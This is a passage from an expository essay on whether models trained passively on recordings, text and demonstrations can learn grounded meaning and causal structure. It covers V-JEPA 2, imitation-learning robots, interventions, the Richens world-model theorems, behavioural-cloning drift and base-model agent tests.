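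Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) describe brain circuits that fit this picture. When an animal moves, its brain sends a copy of the command to its sensory systems, which cancel out the expected effects of the movement, making outside changes easier to notice. Other circuits predict what the body will need and prompt the animal to eat or find shelter before it runs short. These circuits give the animal signals of success and failure that come from its own body rather than from a reward set by somebody else. Such signals bear directly on world-involving standards of success, because an animal that wrongly believes it has found food will stay hungry, however well the belief fits its earlier experience.

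Some of the evidence that Pezzulo and colleagues cite complicates the emphasis on acting. In rats, the grid cells that help track location show organised activity before the animal has any experience of navigating, and movement then adjusts this system to the surroundings. The worm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons, but when researchers kept a worm from moving, its neural activity continued to cycle through patterns for crawling forward, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues take this to be a minimal model of the worm's own movements, largely set up in advance. Animals thus differ from language models in what they inherit as well as in how they learn, so we can't tell from comparing the two how much of the difference comes from acting.

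The best objection to the argument from active inference is that an action somebody else chose can still test a prediction. If a recording includes a woman's command to lift a cup and then the cup spilling over her sleeve, the S-model has to predict the consequences of an action and can get them wrong. With millions of lives on record, it would face more such tests than any person could. Pezzulo and colleagues can answer that these tests suited the people who acted, each of whom had different gaps in their knowledge. A learner that acts for itself can choose the test most likely to expose its own mistake, and it can find out what follows from an action that nobody in the recordings tried. Someone's reasons for acting may also distort what a record shows about causes. These are good reasons to value acting, but they don't show that a passive learner's states can't be about anything. The claim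 in *Generating meaning* is about understanding, which requires more than content.

### What 62 hours of robot data added to a million hours of video

V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, is a closer test than any earlier system of how much a model can learn from watching before it is trained on actions. They first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. Parts of each clip were missing, and the model had to predict the vectors that a slowly updated copy of its own encoder produced for those parts. It didn't have to predict the pixels, because many details, such as the exact movement of leaves, are unpredictable and matter little.

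Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings from the public DROID collection. People had operated the arm by remote control, and the recordings included its position and movements. The second network learned to predict the vector for the next frame from the current frame and the arm's movement. The researchers gave it no information about the operator's task or whether the operator had succeeded.

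A model can learn what cups look like and how they tend to move from video, and it can learn which changes go with which commands from robot data. Suppose a gripper is around a cup in a large number of clips. In half of them the gripper closes and rises, and the cup rises with it 90% of the time. In the other half the gripper stays open, and the cup never moves. A model that sees only the video up to the moment of the command can do no better than predict that the cup will rise with a probability of 0.45. That may be an excellent forecast, but a robot can't use it to decide what to do. A model that also receives the command can predict 0.9 for closing and 0 for staying open, so the robot can choose to close.

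For each task, the robot gets a picture of the desired result. The system proposes many short sequences of movements, predicts a vector for the result of each, and compares it with the vector for the goal picture. It then searches around the best sequences, carries out the first movement of the best one it finds, looks again and makes a new plan. Assran and colleagues tried this on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The system reached the target position every time. Given pictures of intermediate steps, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. When the task was only to grasp the object, it succeeded in 65% of trials with the cup and 25% with the box. Octo, a robot model trained to copy demonstrations, managed the full task in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

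The researchers ran few trials, and the results were sensitive to camera position because the model had to work out from the image which way the arm would move. Meta's follow-up, V-JEPA 2.1 (2026), reports a gain of 20 percentage points in grasping from changing the passive video training to preserve more local detail.

V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that passive video can supply most of what a robot needs for simple tasks, and that a small amount of data with actions can make it usable. Both training stages were passive, though. The robot in the laboratory responded to what it saw, but a failed grasp didn't change the model's weights. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the robot's successes therefore can't give its internal states their content. If those states are about cups, they already were when training on the recordings ended.

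### Robot models that copy demonstrations

Most models that control robots directly, instead of searching for a plan, are vision–language–action models. Developers start with a network already trained on web text and images, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots. OpenVLA (2024), for example, learned from about 970,000 demonstrations. Its developers described each movement with seven numbers, for the position and rotation of the hand and the opening of the gripper, and divided the range of each number into 256 bins. Each bin became a token, so they could train the model to produce movements using the ordinary next-token loss.

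Suppose one of these numbers ranges from 5 centimetres back to 5 centimetres forward, so each bin covers about 0.4 millimetres. If the operator moved the hand 2 centimetres forward, the loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to that bin. Two models that gave it the same probability get the same penalty, even if one put the rest on a movement one millimetre longer and the other put it on a movement in the opposite direction. The first would probably still lift the cup. Other systems avoid this problem, such as Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024), which was trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. It learns to turn random noise into a short series of continuous movements like the recorded one, but it is still learning to match what an operator did.

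Coelho Mollo and Millière see a stronger case for grounding in these models than in earlier combinations of robots and language models. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model turned "bring me an apple" into steps such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple", and separate controllers moved the robot. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière concluded that the body did not contribute to the language model's grounding. They also noted that a step such as "pick up the apple" is a goal, so it succeeds when the world changes to match it, not when it matches the world as it is, as a description does. In their 2026 blog post, they say that training newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series does connect perception, action and success. They think some of these models' internal states persist because those states help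 the system choose actions that bring about a certain result.

For training on demonstrations alone, this needs an extra step. The training program rewards a match with the recorded movement and never checks whether the cup left the table. Success matters earlier, when the operator watches the cup and corrects the grip, and when someone chooses which recordings to keep. A state that carries information about the cup's position can help the model match those movements because the operator was responding to the cup. The recordings therefore provide a world-involving standard indirectly, much as text does when its writers checked their facts. Some newer robot models also learn from their own trials, so an operator doesn't have to have succeeded first.

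The performance of such models doesn't show what they have learned. Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2025) list training data and evaluation among ten open challenges for vision–language–action models. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that nobody can yet verify that these models reason about physics, even though their scores on manipulation benchmarks have risen quickly. A robot might lift a cup because it internally tracks the cup's position and shape, or because the scene looks like one in which an operator made a certain movement. Moving the cup somewhere that no demonstration covered would help distinguish these explanations. If the recordings contained only failed grasps, a model trained to copy them would score best on its training objective by missing the cup in the same way.

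## What can acting reveal about causes that watching cannot?

A learner that only watches can learn how often two things occur together. It usually can't learn whether changing one would change the other, which anyone choosing an action needs to know. The limit is mathematical, so more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. Critics of passive pre-training often cite this limit, but it applies only to observation, and stored data can contain more than observations.

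### A flap and a fan

Imagine a huge collection of photographs of a greenhouse, taken at unrelated moments. A ventilation flap is open in half of them, and a fan is running in half. 40% of the photographs show an open flap and a running fan, and another 40% show a shut flap and a fan that is off. Let X = 1 mean that the flap is open and Y = 1 that the fan is running.

At least three arrangements would produce these photographs. A switch on the flap might start the fan (X causes Y), the fan's draught might blow the flap open (Y causes X), or a hidden timer might control both. If the flap and the fan each independently follow the timer 88.7% of the time, they will match 80% of the time.

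A causal graph shows an arrangement like this as a set of variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops. The photographs fit an arrow in either direction, because the same probabilities can be factored in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

All three arrangements give every possible photograph the same probability, so someone who starts out thinking the arrangements equally likely will still think so after a million photographs.

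Now suppose someone wedges the flap open at random moments and checks the fan. This is an intervention, written do(X = 1). *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the general rule, which is to delete the factor for the variable that was set and keep the others. If X causes Y, deleting P(x) leaves P(y | x), so the fan runs with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, deleting P(x | y) leaves P(y), so the fan runs with probability 0.5. The probability is also 0.5 if a timer controls both, since wedging the flap doesn't affect the timer.

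Each trial in which the fan runs multiplies the odds that the flap starts it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Each trial in which it stays off multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the flap does start the fan, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by this much per trial:

0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.00. Dividing by 0.193 gives 15.5, so about sixteen trials are enough on average. After 16 trials, the odds are 29 to 1 if the fan ran in 13 of them, but only 7 to 1 if it ran in 12. Distinguishing the draught from the timer takes a similar number of trials in which someone switches the fan by hand and watches the flap.

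The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, often called seeing, doing and imagining. We can answer questions about seeing from the photographs and questions about doing from the trials. A question about imagining would be whether the fan, which ran after someone opened the flap, would have run even with the flap shut. Even perfect knowledge of the trials leaves this open, because nobody can run the same occasion both ways. If the fan runs 80% of the time with the flap open and 20% with it shut, the probability that it would have stayed off on that occasion with the flap shut could be anything from 75% to 100%.

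Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, as Richens and Everitt summarise it, observations alone can almost never answer every question about the effects of actions.

### When watching is enough

Observation can identify causes if the learner can justifiably assume something about how the data arose. If the photographs show the timer, and the flap and fan have no other common cause, the learner can limit the comparison to photographs in which the timer is on. In these, the fan runs 88.7% of the time whether the flap is open or shut, so the flap has no effect on it. Epidemiologists reason this way when they compare smokers with non-smokers of the same age, and they go wrong if they miss a common cause.

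A third variable can also show which of two correlated variables causes the other. Suppose a heater turns on and off independently of the flap, but both are correlated with the fan. If the fan caused either of them, the heater and the flap would be correlated with each other. So both must affect the fan, provided that there are no hidden common causes and no influences cancel out exactly.

Sometimes the noise reveals which variable is the cause. Patrik Hoyer and colleagues showed in 2008 that this can work when an effect equals some function of its cause plus independent noise. For example, suppose the cause is a die roll and the effect is that number plus 0 or 1 from a coin toss. Every roll leaves two possible sums. In the other direction, a sum of 4 leaves two possible rolls but a sum of 1 leaves only one, so the noise would have to depend on the sum. This method can't help with the flap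 and the fan, because their data look the same in both directions.

Film would also show the order of events. If the flap always opens before the fan starts, the fan isn't blowing it open, but a timer might still be opening the flap and then starting the fan.

Stored data can also span a change in the system. If the photographs continue through a summer when a gardener kept the flap wedged open, and the fan's share rises from 50% to 80%, the flap probably affects the fan, as long as nothing else changed that summer. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) describes a related test for pairs of variables. After an intervention on the cause, a model whose arrow points from cause to effect adapts to the new data much faster than one whose arrow is reversed.

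### Passive data can contain experiments

The gardener's summer is an intervention, even though the person studying the photographs took no part in it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about text: "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." The results in a scientific paper are experimental even for a reader who didn't run the experiment, and the web is full of experiments, debugging sessions, and instructions followed by reports of what happened.

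If a gardener writes that she wedged the flap open at sixteen random moments and the fan ran thirteen times, a reader who trusts her can move from even odds that the flap affects the fan to 29 to 1, just as she did. A language model can learn from such reports too. After a description of a forced opening, it gets a lower average next-token loss by giving "the fan ran" a probability of 0.8 than by giving it 0.5. Training on stored text therefore penalises a model for getting a causal fact wrong, to the extent that the reports are honest.

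Pearl argued that a system that optimises some property of observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, can't get beyond the level of seeing. Lampinen and colleagues reply that reports of interventions, and especially explanations of them, may supply that reference. Moritz Willig and colleagues object that a language model only repeats causal knowledge found in its training text. That may be true of many answers, but the limit on observation doesn't prove it, because that limit applies to data without interventions.

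A system can also act without running an experiment. A program that chooses which photograph to open next affects its own inputs, but it will never learn more about the fan than the photographs contain. Recorded actions can also mislead. If the gardener tends to open the flap when she hears the timer click, her diary will show the fan running after most openings even if the flap has no effect on the fan.

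A reader who doesn't know the conditions of a report can therefore learn little from it. Suppose there is an even chance that the gardener picked her moments at random or followed the timer, and that following it would make the fan run 80% of the time in any case. Her thirteen runs out of sixteen then give odds of only 1.9 to 1. A longer diary wouldn't help much, because the odds can't exceed 2 to 1 until the reader finds out how she chose. Selective reporting can be worse. If people post about their fans only when the fan started, a thousand posts don't change the odds unless the reader knows how many people tried.

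Reports also can't settle how a new device works. A model can apply what it has read about similar controllers to one installed last week, but only by assuming that the new one behaves like them. If two wirings are equally plausible and no existing record distinguishes them, somebody has to intervene. Lampinen and colleagues accept this even for the agents they trained on records of experts' experiments. Those agents still had to run their own experiments on unfamiliar systems. A model could ask a user to wedge the flap open and report back, but it would then no longer be passive, because its output would have changed its next input.

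### What an agent needs to cope with change

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its surroundings if it keeps making good decisions when they change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. She can't try random decisions on them to see what happens, so to decide well from the start, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

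In the formal version, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome was. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best possible. Other people may then set or transform any variable in the environment, or pick one of several such interventions by lottery. The agent knows the intervention or the lottery but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt show that for almost all tasks of this kind, anyone who knew the agent's optimal decision under every lottery could reconstruct the causal graph, with its probabilities, for everything that influences the utility.

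In the greenhouse example, an agent's decisions can reveal causes. The agent sees neither the flap nor the fan, and earns a point for guessing correctly whether the fan is running. With probability q someone switches the fan off, and otherwise someone wedges the flap open. If the flap starts the fan, the fan is running with probability 0.8(1 − q), so the agent should guess "running" until q reaches 0.375. If the flap does nothing, the probability is 0.5(1 − q), and the agent should guess "off" for any q above zero. An outsider who sees the agent change its guess at q = 0.375 can work out that the fan runs with probability 0.8 when the flap is wedged open.

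If the agent has small regret, the errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to that regret, and weak arrows may be missing. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

The premises are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and the best decision must depend on what the environment is like. The proof also covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the utility by changing the environment, so it applies to guessing about the fan but not to controlling it. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends the result beyond such tasks.

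### What an agent needs to reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. It can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, where δ is its failure rate.

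The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. For example, an agent has to open the flap ten times, but first it must press one of two buttons. One commits it to the fan starting at most k times, and the other to more than k times. If each opening starts the fan with probability 0.8, the chance of at most seven starts is 32% and the chance of at most eight is 62%. The best agent therefore changes buttons between k = 7 and k = 8, which shows that the probability is close to 0.8. For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate obtained in this way is at most:

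√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.19 for goals of 11 steps and 0.06 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that pursues only goals for the next step needs no such model, because it can pick the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work.

This model contains less causal information than the graph in the 2024 theorem. It gives the probability of each next state after each action, but it may not show which of two variables in the same state affects the other. If pressing a button changes both the flap and the fan by the time the agent next looks, the agent can plan without knowing which one drives the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

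### Replies and extensions from 2026

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, dispute the premise that an agent can be good at everything. They prove that a suboptimal agent that chooses each action from the current state and goal alone will, for any failure rate below 1, exceed that rate on some long enough goal. The proof by Richens and colleagues needs only n simple goals, not every possible one, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. Lu and colleagues also show that good performance on goals that isolate one transition guarantees an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, even if the agent performs badly on other goals. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model but can't use the agent to learn about an unknown environment.

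The goals in the 2025 theorem are unusual, and an agent with a more ordinary goal may reveal much less. The LessWrong post *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* says that a policy optimal for one reward function reveals only the best action in each state. With 20 states and five actions, that gives about 46 bits (20 × log₂ 5) to describe 100 distributions over next states, one for each state-action pair.

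Other work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) covers partly hidden environments that can be reset. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals. Nayebi finds that such performance determines the effects of actions but generally not what would have happened otherwise. He also notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states when none of its goals depend on the difference. Dalla Riva found the same gap in the next-token loss.

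### Containing a model and having learned it by acting

Neither Richens theorem shows that an agent has to acquire its model by acting. Both start with a competent policy and derive what information it contains. Richens and Everitt say their result holds however the agent was trained, but that no agent can learn a causal model its training data fail to identify. The data must therefore include somebody's interventions or satisfy assumptions like those used for the die and the coin. In the greenhouse example, the gardener's report might meet this requirement, though the photographs would not.

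In their 2025 experiment, Richens and colleagues generated between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions in an environment with 20 states and five actions, then trained agents on these records. Because the actions were random, what an agent had learned did not affect what it saw next, and it could have learned equally well from another machine's log. For goals of depth 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.156 with the shortest records to 0.032 with the longest, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The agents were designed to plan with explicit models, so the experiment tests the recovery method, not whether models develop without being built in.

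The theorems also leave open whether any state inside the agent is about the world. Richens and colleagues caution that they have proved only that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. Their proofs don't depend on the policy's history, so they would apply equally to a competent Swamp LLM, whose states, on a teleosemantic theory, aren't about anything.

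## Can a model learn to act from records of others acting?

A policy trained by behavioural cloning has only predicted recorded actions, but when it starts to act, its own actions determine what it observes next. Small errors can then carry it into situations that the records don't cover. It can also mistakenly treat its own actions as if someone with more information had chosen them.

### Drifting away from the records

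Suppose a gardener steers a cart along a narrow path for 100 steps at a time, and a network learns to copy her steering from recordings. While the cart is on the path, the network steers differently from her in one step out of 1,000. She never left the path, so her recordings don't show how to get back onto it. If a single wrong turn takes the cart off the path for good, it will spend about 4.9 of its 100 steps off the path on average. Over 200 steps, the average is 18.8, nearly four times as many.

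*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general bound on how much worse a copier can do than the expert it copies. Let e be the probability that the copier's action differs from the expert's in the situations the expert met, and let T be the number of steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. The copier's expected total loss can then exceed the expert's by up to eT², which is 10 for e = 0.001 and T = 100. On some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

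The same risk applies to models trained on text, because teacher forcing gives them the correct history throughout training. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen of a predictor that errs once in 1,000 steps when given correct histories. By his formula, it makes an average of about 4.7 errors in 100 steps when it must continue from its own predictions, compared with 0.1 when given correct histories.

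Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The network first trains on the gardener's recordings. It then steers the cart itself while she notes what she would have done in every situation it reaches, including those off the path. The program adds her notes to the dataset, retrains the network on everything collected so far, and repeats the process.

If e is now the error rate in situations that the network itself reaches, the extra cost is at most ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the gardener takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1, the bound is 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If the cart can roll into a pond and end the run, the gardener can't correct the mistake, so u may be close to 100 and the bound returns to about 10.

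DAgger is a form of active interaction, because the network's steering determines which situations enter its training data. But training still scores each action against the gardener's, so it can't correct her mistakes.

### Why longer tasks may not need many more demonstrations

For years, researchers took the T² bound to mean that, on long tasks, copying stored demonstrations is much harder than learning with live corrections. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this is often too pessimistic. The bound is correct for a fixed per-step error e, but e needn't stay fixed as tasks get longer, because a longer demonstration contains more examples of what the expert does.

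Foster and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that the copier departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. The two meet the same situations until the first departure, so this probability can be measured along either one's path. When the copier trains with the logarithmic loss, which is also used in next-token training, the limit depends on the number of demonstrations and the variety of rules the copier might learn, but not on the episode length T. If a set of demonstrations keeps departures to 10% of episodes, the loss in task performance is at most 10 over 100 steps and 20 over 200 steps, so doubling the length doubles the maximum loss instead of quadrupling it.

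This requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a copier that applies one rule at every step and can represent the expert's rule. Then live corrections bring no general improvement. If the expert's actions vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of T, with or without live corrections. The dependence on length can also return if the copier can't represent the expert's rule.

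Foster and colleagues tested copiers with the same architecture as the expert, so the second condition held. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between copier and expert did not grow with episode length. It did grow in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complicated rule.

They also describe cases in which interaction still helps. Suppose a sign beside the path shows the whole route. The gardener knows the way and never goes to look at the sign, so a learner that copies the gardener won't either, and nothing in DAgger would send the cart there. A learner that deliberately looked for information could read the sign and learn the route much faster.

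### Errors that stay in a language model's context

Language models show a kind of drift on long tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which models repeatedly looked up numbers and added them to a running total. It reports that accuracy at each step declined as the task went on, and that earlier errors in the context caused further errors, regardless of model size. The effect disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

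*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models performed much better when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context, so that each model saw fewer of its past mistakes. This works for a running total, where only the last value matters, but not for a task that depends on something said much earlier. Prompting the models to check their own work did not remove the effect of past mistakes.

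These models had already been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, but it does show that e can rise during a run. The cart in the example steers equally well until it leaves the path, whereas a language model's mistakes stay in its context and can make the next step less reliable.

### The prize and the frog

Copying can also fail when the model predicts the expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. The expert has been told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

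In the records, the expert opens box 1 half the time and box 2 half the time, and always finds a prize. The best predictor therefore gives each box a probability of 0.5 and, once a box is open, gives the prize a probability of 1. These predictions are correct for the expert. But if the model chooses a box by sampling from its own predictions, it opens one at random, predicts a prize with certainty, and finds a frog half the time.

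Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the prize's location caused it. The model infers the prize's location from its own choice in the same way, even though the location did not cause that choice. More data of this kind would not help, because the prediction of a prize is always correct in the records.

The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention. As with the wedged greenhouse flap, this means deleting the factor that says how the action normally comes about, which here is the expert's rule for choosing a box given the prize's location. The two predictions are:

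P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

Once the box is open, its contents still count as evidence. A model can therefore learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it chose them.

The difference matters more when choices repeat. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls lever 3 first and wins nothing. The table shows the probability the model should then assign to lever 3 being the best, for each way of treating its own pull.

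| | Pull counted as evidence | Pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the pull, before the result | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After winning nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

When the model treats its own pull as evidence, losing on lever 3 leaves it more confident in that lever than it was at the start, so it is likely to pull it again. In one simulated run of 20 pulls, the model pulled lever 3 nineteen times and won only five times overall, although lever 1 was the best. It settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs of this kind. In all three runs where it treated its pulls as interventions, the model tried several levers and ended up mostly pulling lever 1.

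### When copied choices mislead a language model

A language model's output becomes part of its context, where it looks the same as text written by someone else. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that answers a question about the menu with "cheeseburgers". The customer corrects the chatbot, but it gives the same answer the next time the question comes up. In stored text, a statement about the menu is evidence about the menu, because its author had probably read one. The chatbot's own statement is not evidence about the menu, but it affects the next prediction as if it were.

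How much this matters depends on what else the model observes. If each box had a window, the model could see the prize before choosing, and its choice would add no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible when observations reveal most of what the expert knew. It is worst when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more.

They also propose a training method that avoids the problem, called counterfactual teaching. The model acts, then an expert who knows the hidden facts reveals what the right action would have been, and the loss depends on the probability the model had given to that action. The episode continues from the model's own action. This resembles DAgger but serves a different purpose. DAgger becomes less useful as the copier gets closer to predicting the expert perfectly, while the two-box problem remains even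 for a perfect predictor.

Stored demonstrations can't replace the live expert in general. If a recording begins with the expert opening box 1 but the model opens box 2, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The training program could switch to a recording that begins with box 2, but in that one the prize is in box 2, so the model would again learn that whichever box it opens contains the prize. Ortega and colleagues conclude that training on demonstrations alone requires an assumption about what the expert knew.

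### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

The two-box problem arises because the expert knew the answer before the recording started. If the expert had to find out the answer, the recording would show how. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to do new experiments successfully by reading about earlier ones.

The simplest task has five variables, A to E, connected by a new causal graph in every episode. An agent first gets five steps to set variables to high or low values and observe what happens to the rest. It is then told which variable to maximise, and its reward depends on the value that variable reaches. The expert in the records sets each variable once, works out the graph from the results, and makes the best choice. A network is trained by behavioural cloning on these records, without acting during training.

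The training episodes used 1,277 possible graph structures, and D did not affect E in any of them, even through other variables. The two could still be correlated if something else affected both. The researchers then let the trained network act in graphs where D was the most important influence on E, and asked it to maximise E. The network earned close to the maximum reward, even in episodes where setting D was the best action. A network that had only memorised which variables affect which would have ignored D.

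Simpler methods can also earn some reward in this task, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with those of four baselines:

- The first repeated whichever action had been followed by the highest value of the goal variable.
- The second chose the action that had changed the goal variable most, and reversed it if the change was downwards.
- The third chose the variable most strongly related to the goal in the observed values.
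- The fourth did the same after controlling for the remaining variables.

The network's choices matched the expert's more often than they matched any of these. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the network had learned only to follow correlations, though it doesn't show exactly what the network computed.

A second version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The expert experimented only on the marked variables. When the cue marked a combination that had never occurred in training, the network soon learned to test each marked variable once and no others. So it had learned to adapt its experiments to the cue rather than repeat a fixed list of actions.

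These successes are compatible with the argument about the two boxes. The expert's experiments didn't depend on hidden knowledge of the graph, and its final choice depended on results that the network could also see. A network that repeats the experiments therefore gets the same kind of information the expert had, and can use its own results as the expert did.

Training could have kept an internal state because that state tracked what the expert was responding to, as with robot models that copy an operator watching the cup. Here, the expert was responding to the variable that affected the goal. Lampinen and colleagues measured the network's actions, not its internal states, so we don't know whether it had such a state.

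### It has to act when tested

All of this depends on the network being able to intervene when it is given a new graph, because it learned from the records a method for finding causes. Lampinen and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing, so the network could see the variables' natural values but couldn't set any of them. It did much worse on both familiar and new kinds of graph, and worse still with no exploration phase.

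The method also depended on variety in the records. When the training set had 428 graph structures instead of 1,277, the network performed worse on the new links. With 195, it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting, or fitting details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. When the researchers trained it on graphs with linear effects and tested it on nonlinear ones, it still earned over 75% of the maximum reward.

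Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. Their graphs are small and contain no loops, whereas many real systems have feedback. The agents had exactly the right number of inputs and outputs for the variables, and few experiments to choose from. They also say that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning, and that learning only from examples of good behaviour can be hard without anything to correct mistakes. The episodes were also short, so drift had little chance to build up.

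### What explanations add

In a harder set of tasks, the agent saw images of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. It earned a reward for picking the odd one out, but only one of the three features counted in each episode, and nothing in the images showed which. The agent could use a magic wand to change one of an object's features. For example, it could make one object unique in colour, then test whether picking that object earned a reward. After three such trials, it had to choose without the wand.

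The agents again learned from an expert's records, but also learned to predict short explanations, such as a statement that shape was the feature that mattered. They then handled new combinations of features and a harder arrangement of objects than any in training. Agents trained without the explanations learned the tasks less readily.

Explanations could even help agents choose between causes that the other data could not distinguish. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the other data did not show which feature earned the reward. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and agents trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. Text can therefore help a passive learner when the record is confounded, but the learner then depends on whoever wrote the text.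 The records fitted all three explanations equally well, so a wrong explanation would presumably have guided the agents just as effectively as a right one.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had trained only on next-token prediction. The prompt contained four worked examples in which, for example, only colour or shape mattered. The model then played a new game in which texture mattered, choosing its experiments and its final answer from short lists of options. It succeeded when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they showed only the actions and results.

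The researchers helped the model somewhat by trying ten prompts for each condition and keeping the one that worked best on the two features in the examples. The order of the experiments in the examples also mattered. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right feature, the model did much worse at games about texture, which the expert always tested last. The result shows that a model without any post-training can apply a method of experimenting to a new case, at least in a small game with strong guidance.

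### How well do base models act?

Until recently, hardly anyone tested base models (models that have been pre-trained but not tuned further) on long practical tasks. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) considered such tests infeasible because base models struggle with instructions and long exchanges, so in *APTBench* they turned records of successful runs into questions, such as which command should come next. These questions keep the model on the expert's path, so they can't show whether it would drift from that path when choosing its own actions.

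A year later, an overlapping team found a way to run the whole task. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, presented each task as a document for the model to continue. The model writes a thought and a command, a program runs the command on a real computer system and adds the result to the document, and the model continues from there. They tested six base models without changing any weights:

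| Task | Lowest success rate in one attempt | Highest success rate in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing reported faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.00% | 39.23% |
| Working in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 12.50% | 26.69% |
| Finding answers by searching documents (BrowseComp-Plus) | 14.64% | 29.44% |

The lowest and highest scores on the software task came from two Qwen models of similar size, one generation apart, so size doesn't explain the range.

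These models chose most of their commands themselves and had to respond to results that no stored document contained, but they had some help. Each run began with a few steps borrowed from a model already tuned to follow instructions. These steps could show where files were or open relevant ones, though Qin and colleagues checked that they didn't reveal the solution. A model also received one hint if it tried to submit its work before changing any file or kept repeating the same command. The software problems come from public projects, so some of them, or their solutions, may also have been in the training text.

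Some of the ability may come from records of agents at work, which developers now include in pre-training. Qin and colleagues followed one of their own models through five stages of pre-training. After the second stage, which included questions, answers and instructions but no records of agents, the model fixed 10.15% of the software faults. It fixed 27.30% after the third stage and 30.65% after the fifth. The third stage introduced records resembling agents' runs but also quadrupled the length of the text the model trained on at once, so it is unclear how much the records contributed to the jump.

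Ordinary coding tests do not reliably predict how well a model will act after tuning. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared ten base models' scores on such tests with how well their tuned versions fixed software faults. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite, ranged from 0.830 for one coding test to −0.394 for another. Evidently, writing a correct short program takes only some of the skills a model needs to keep working on a changing set of files.

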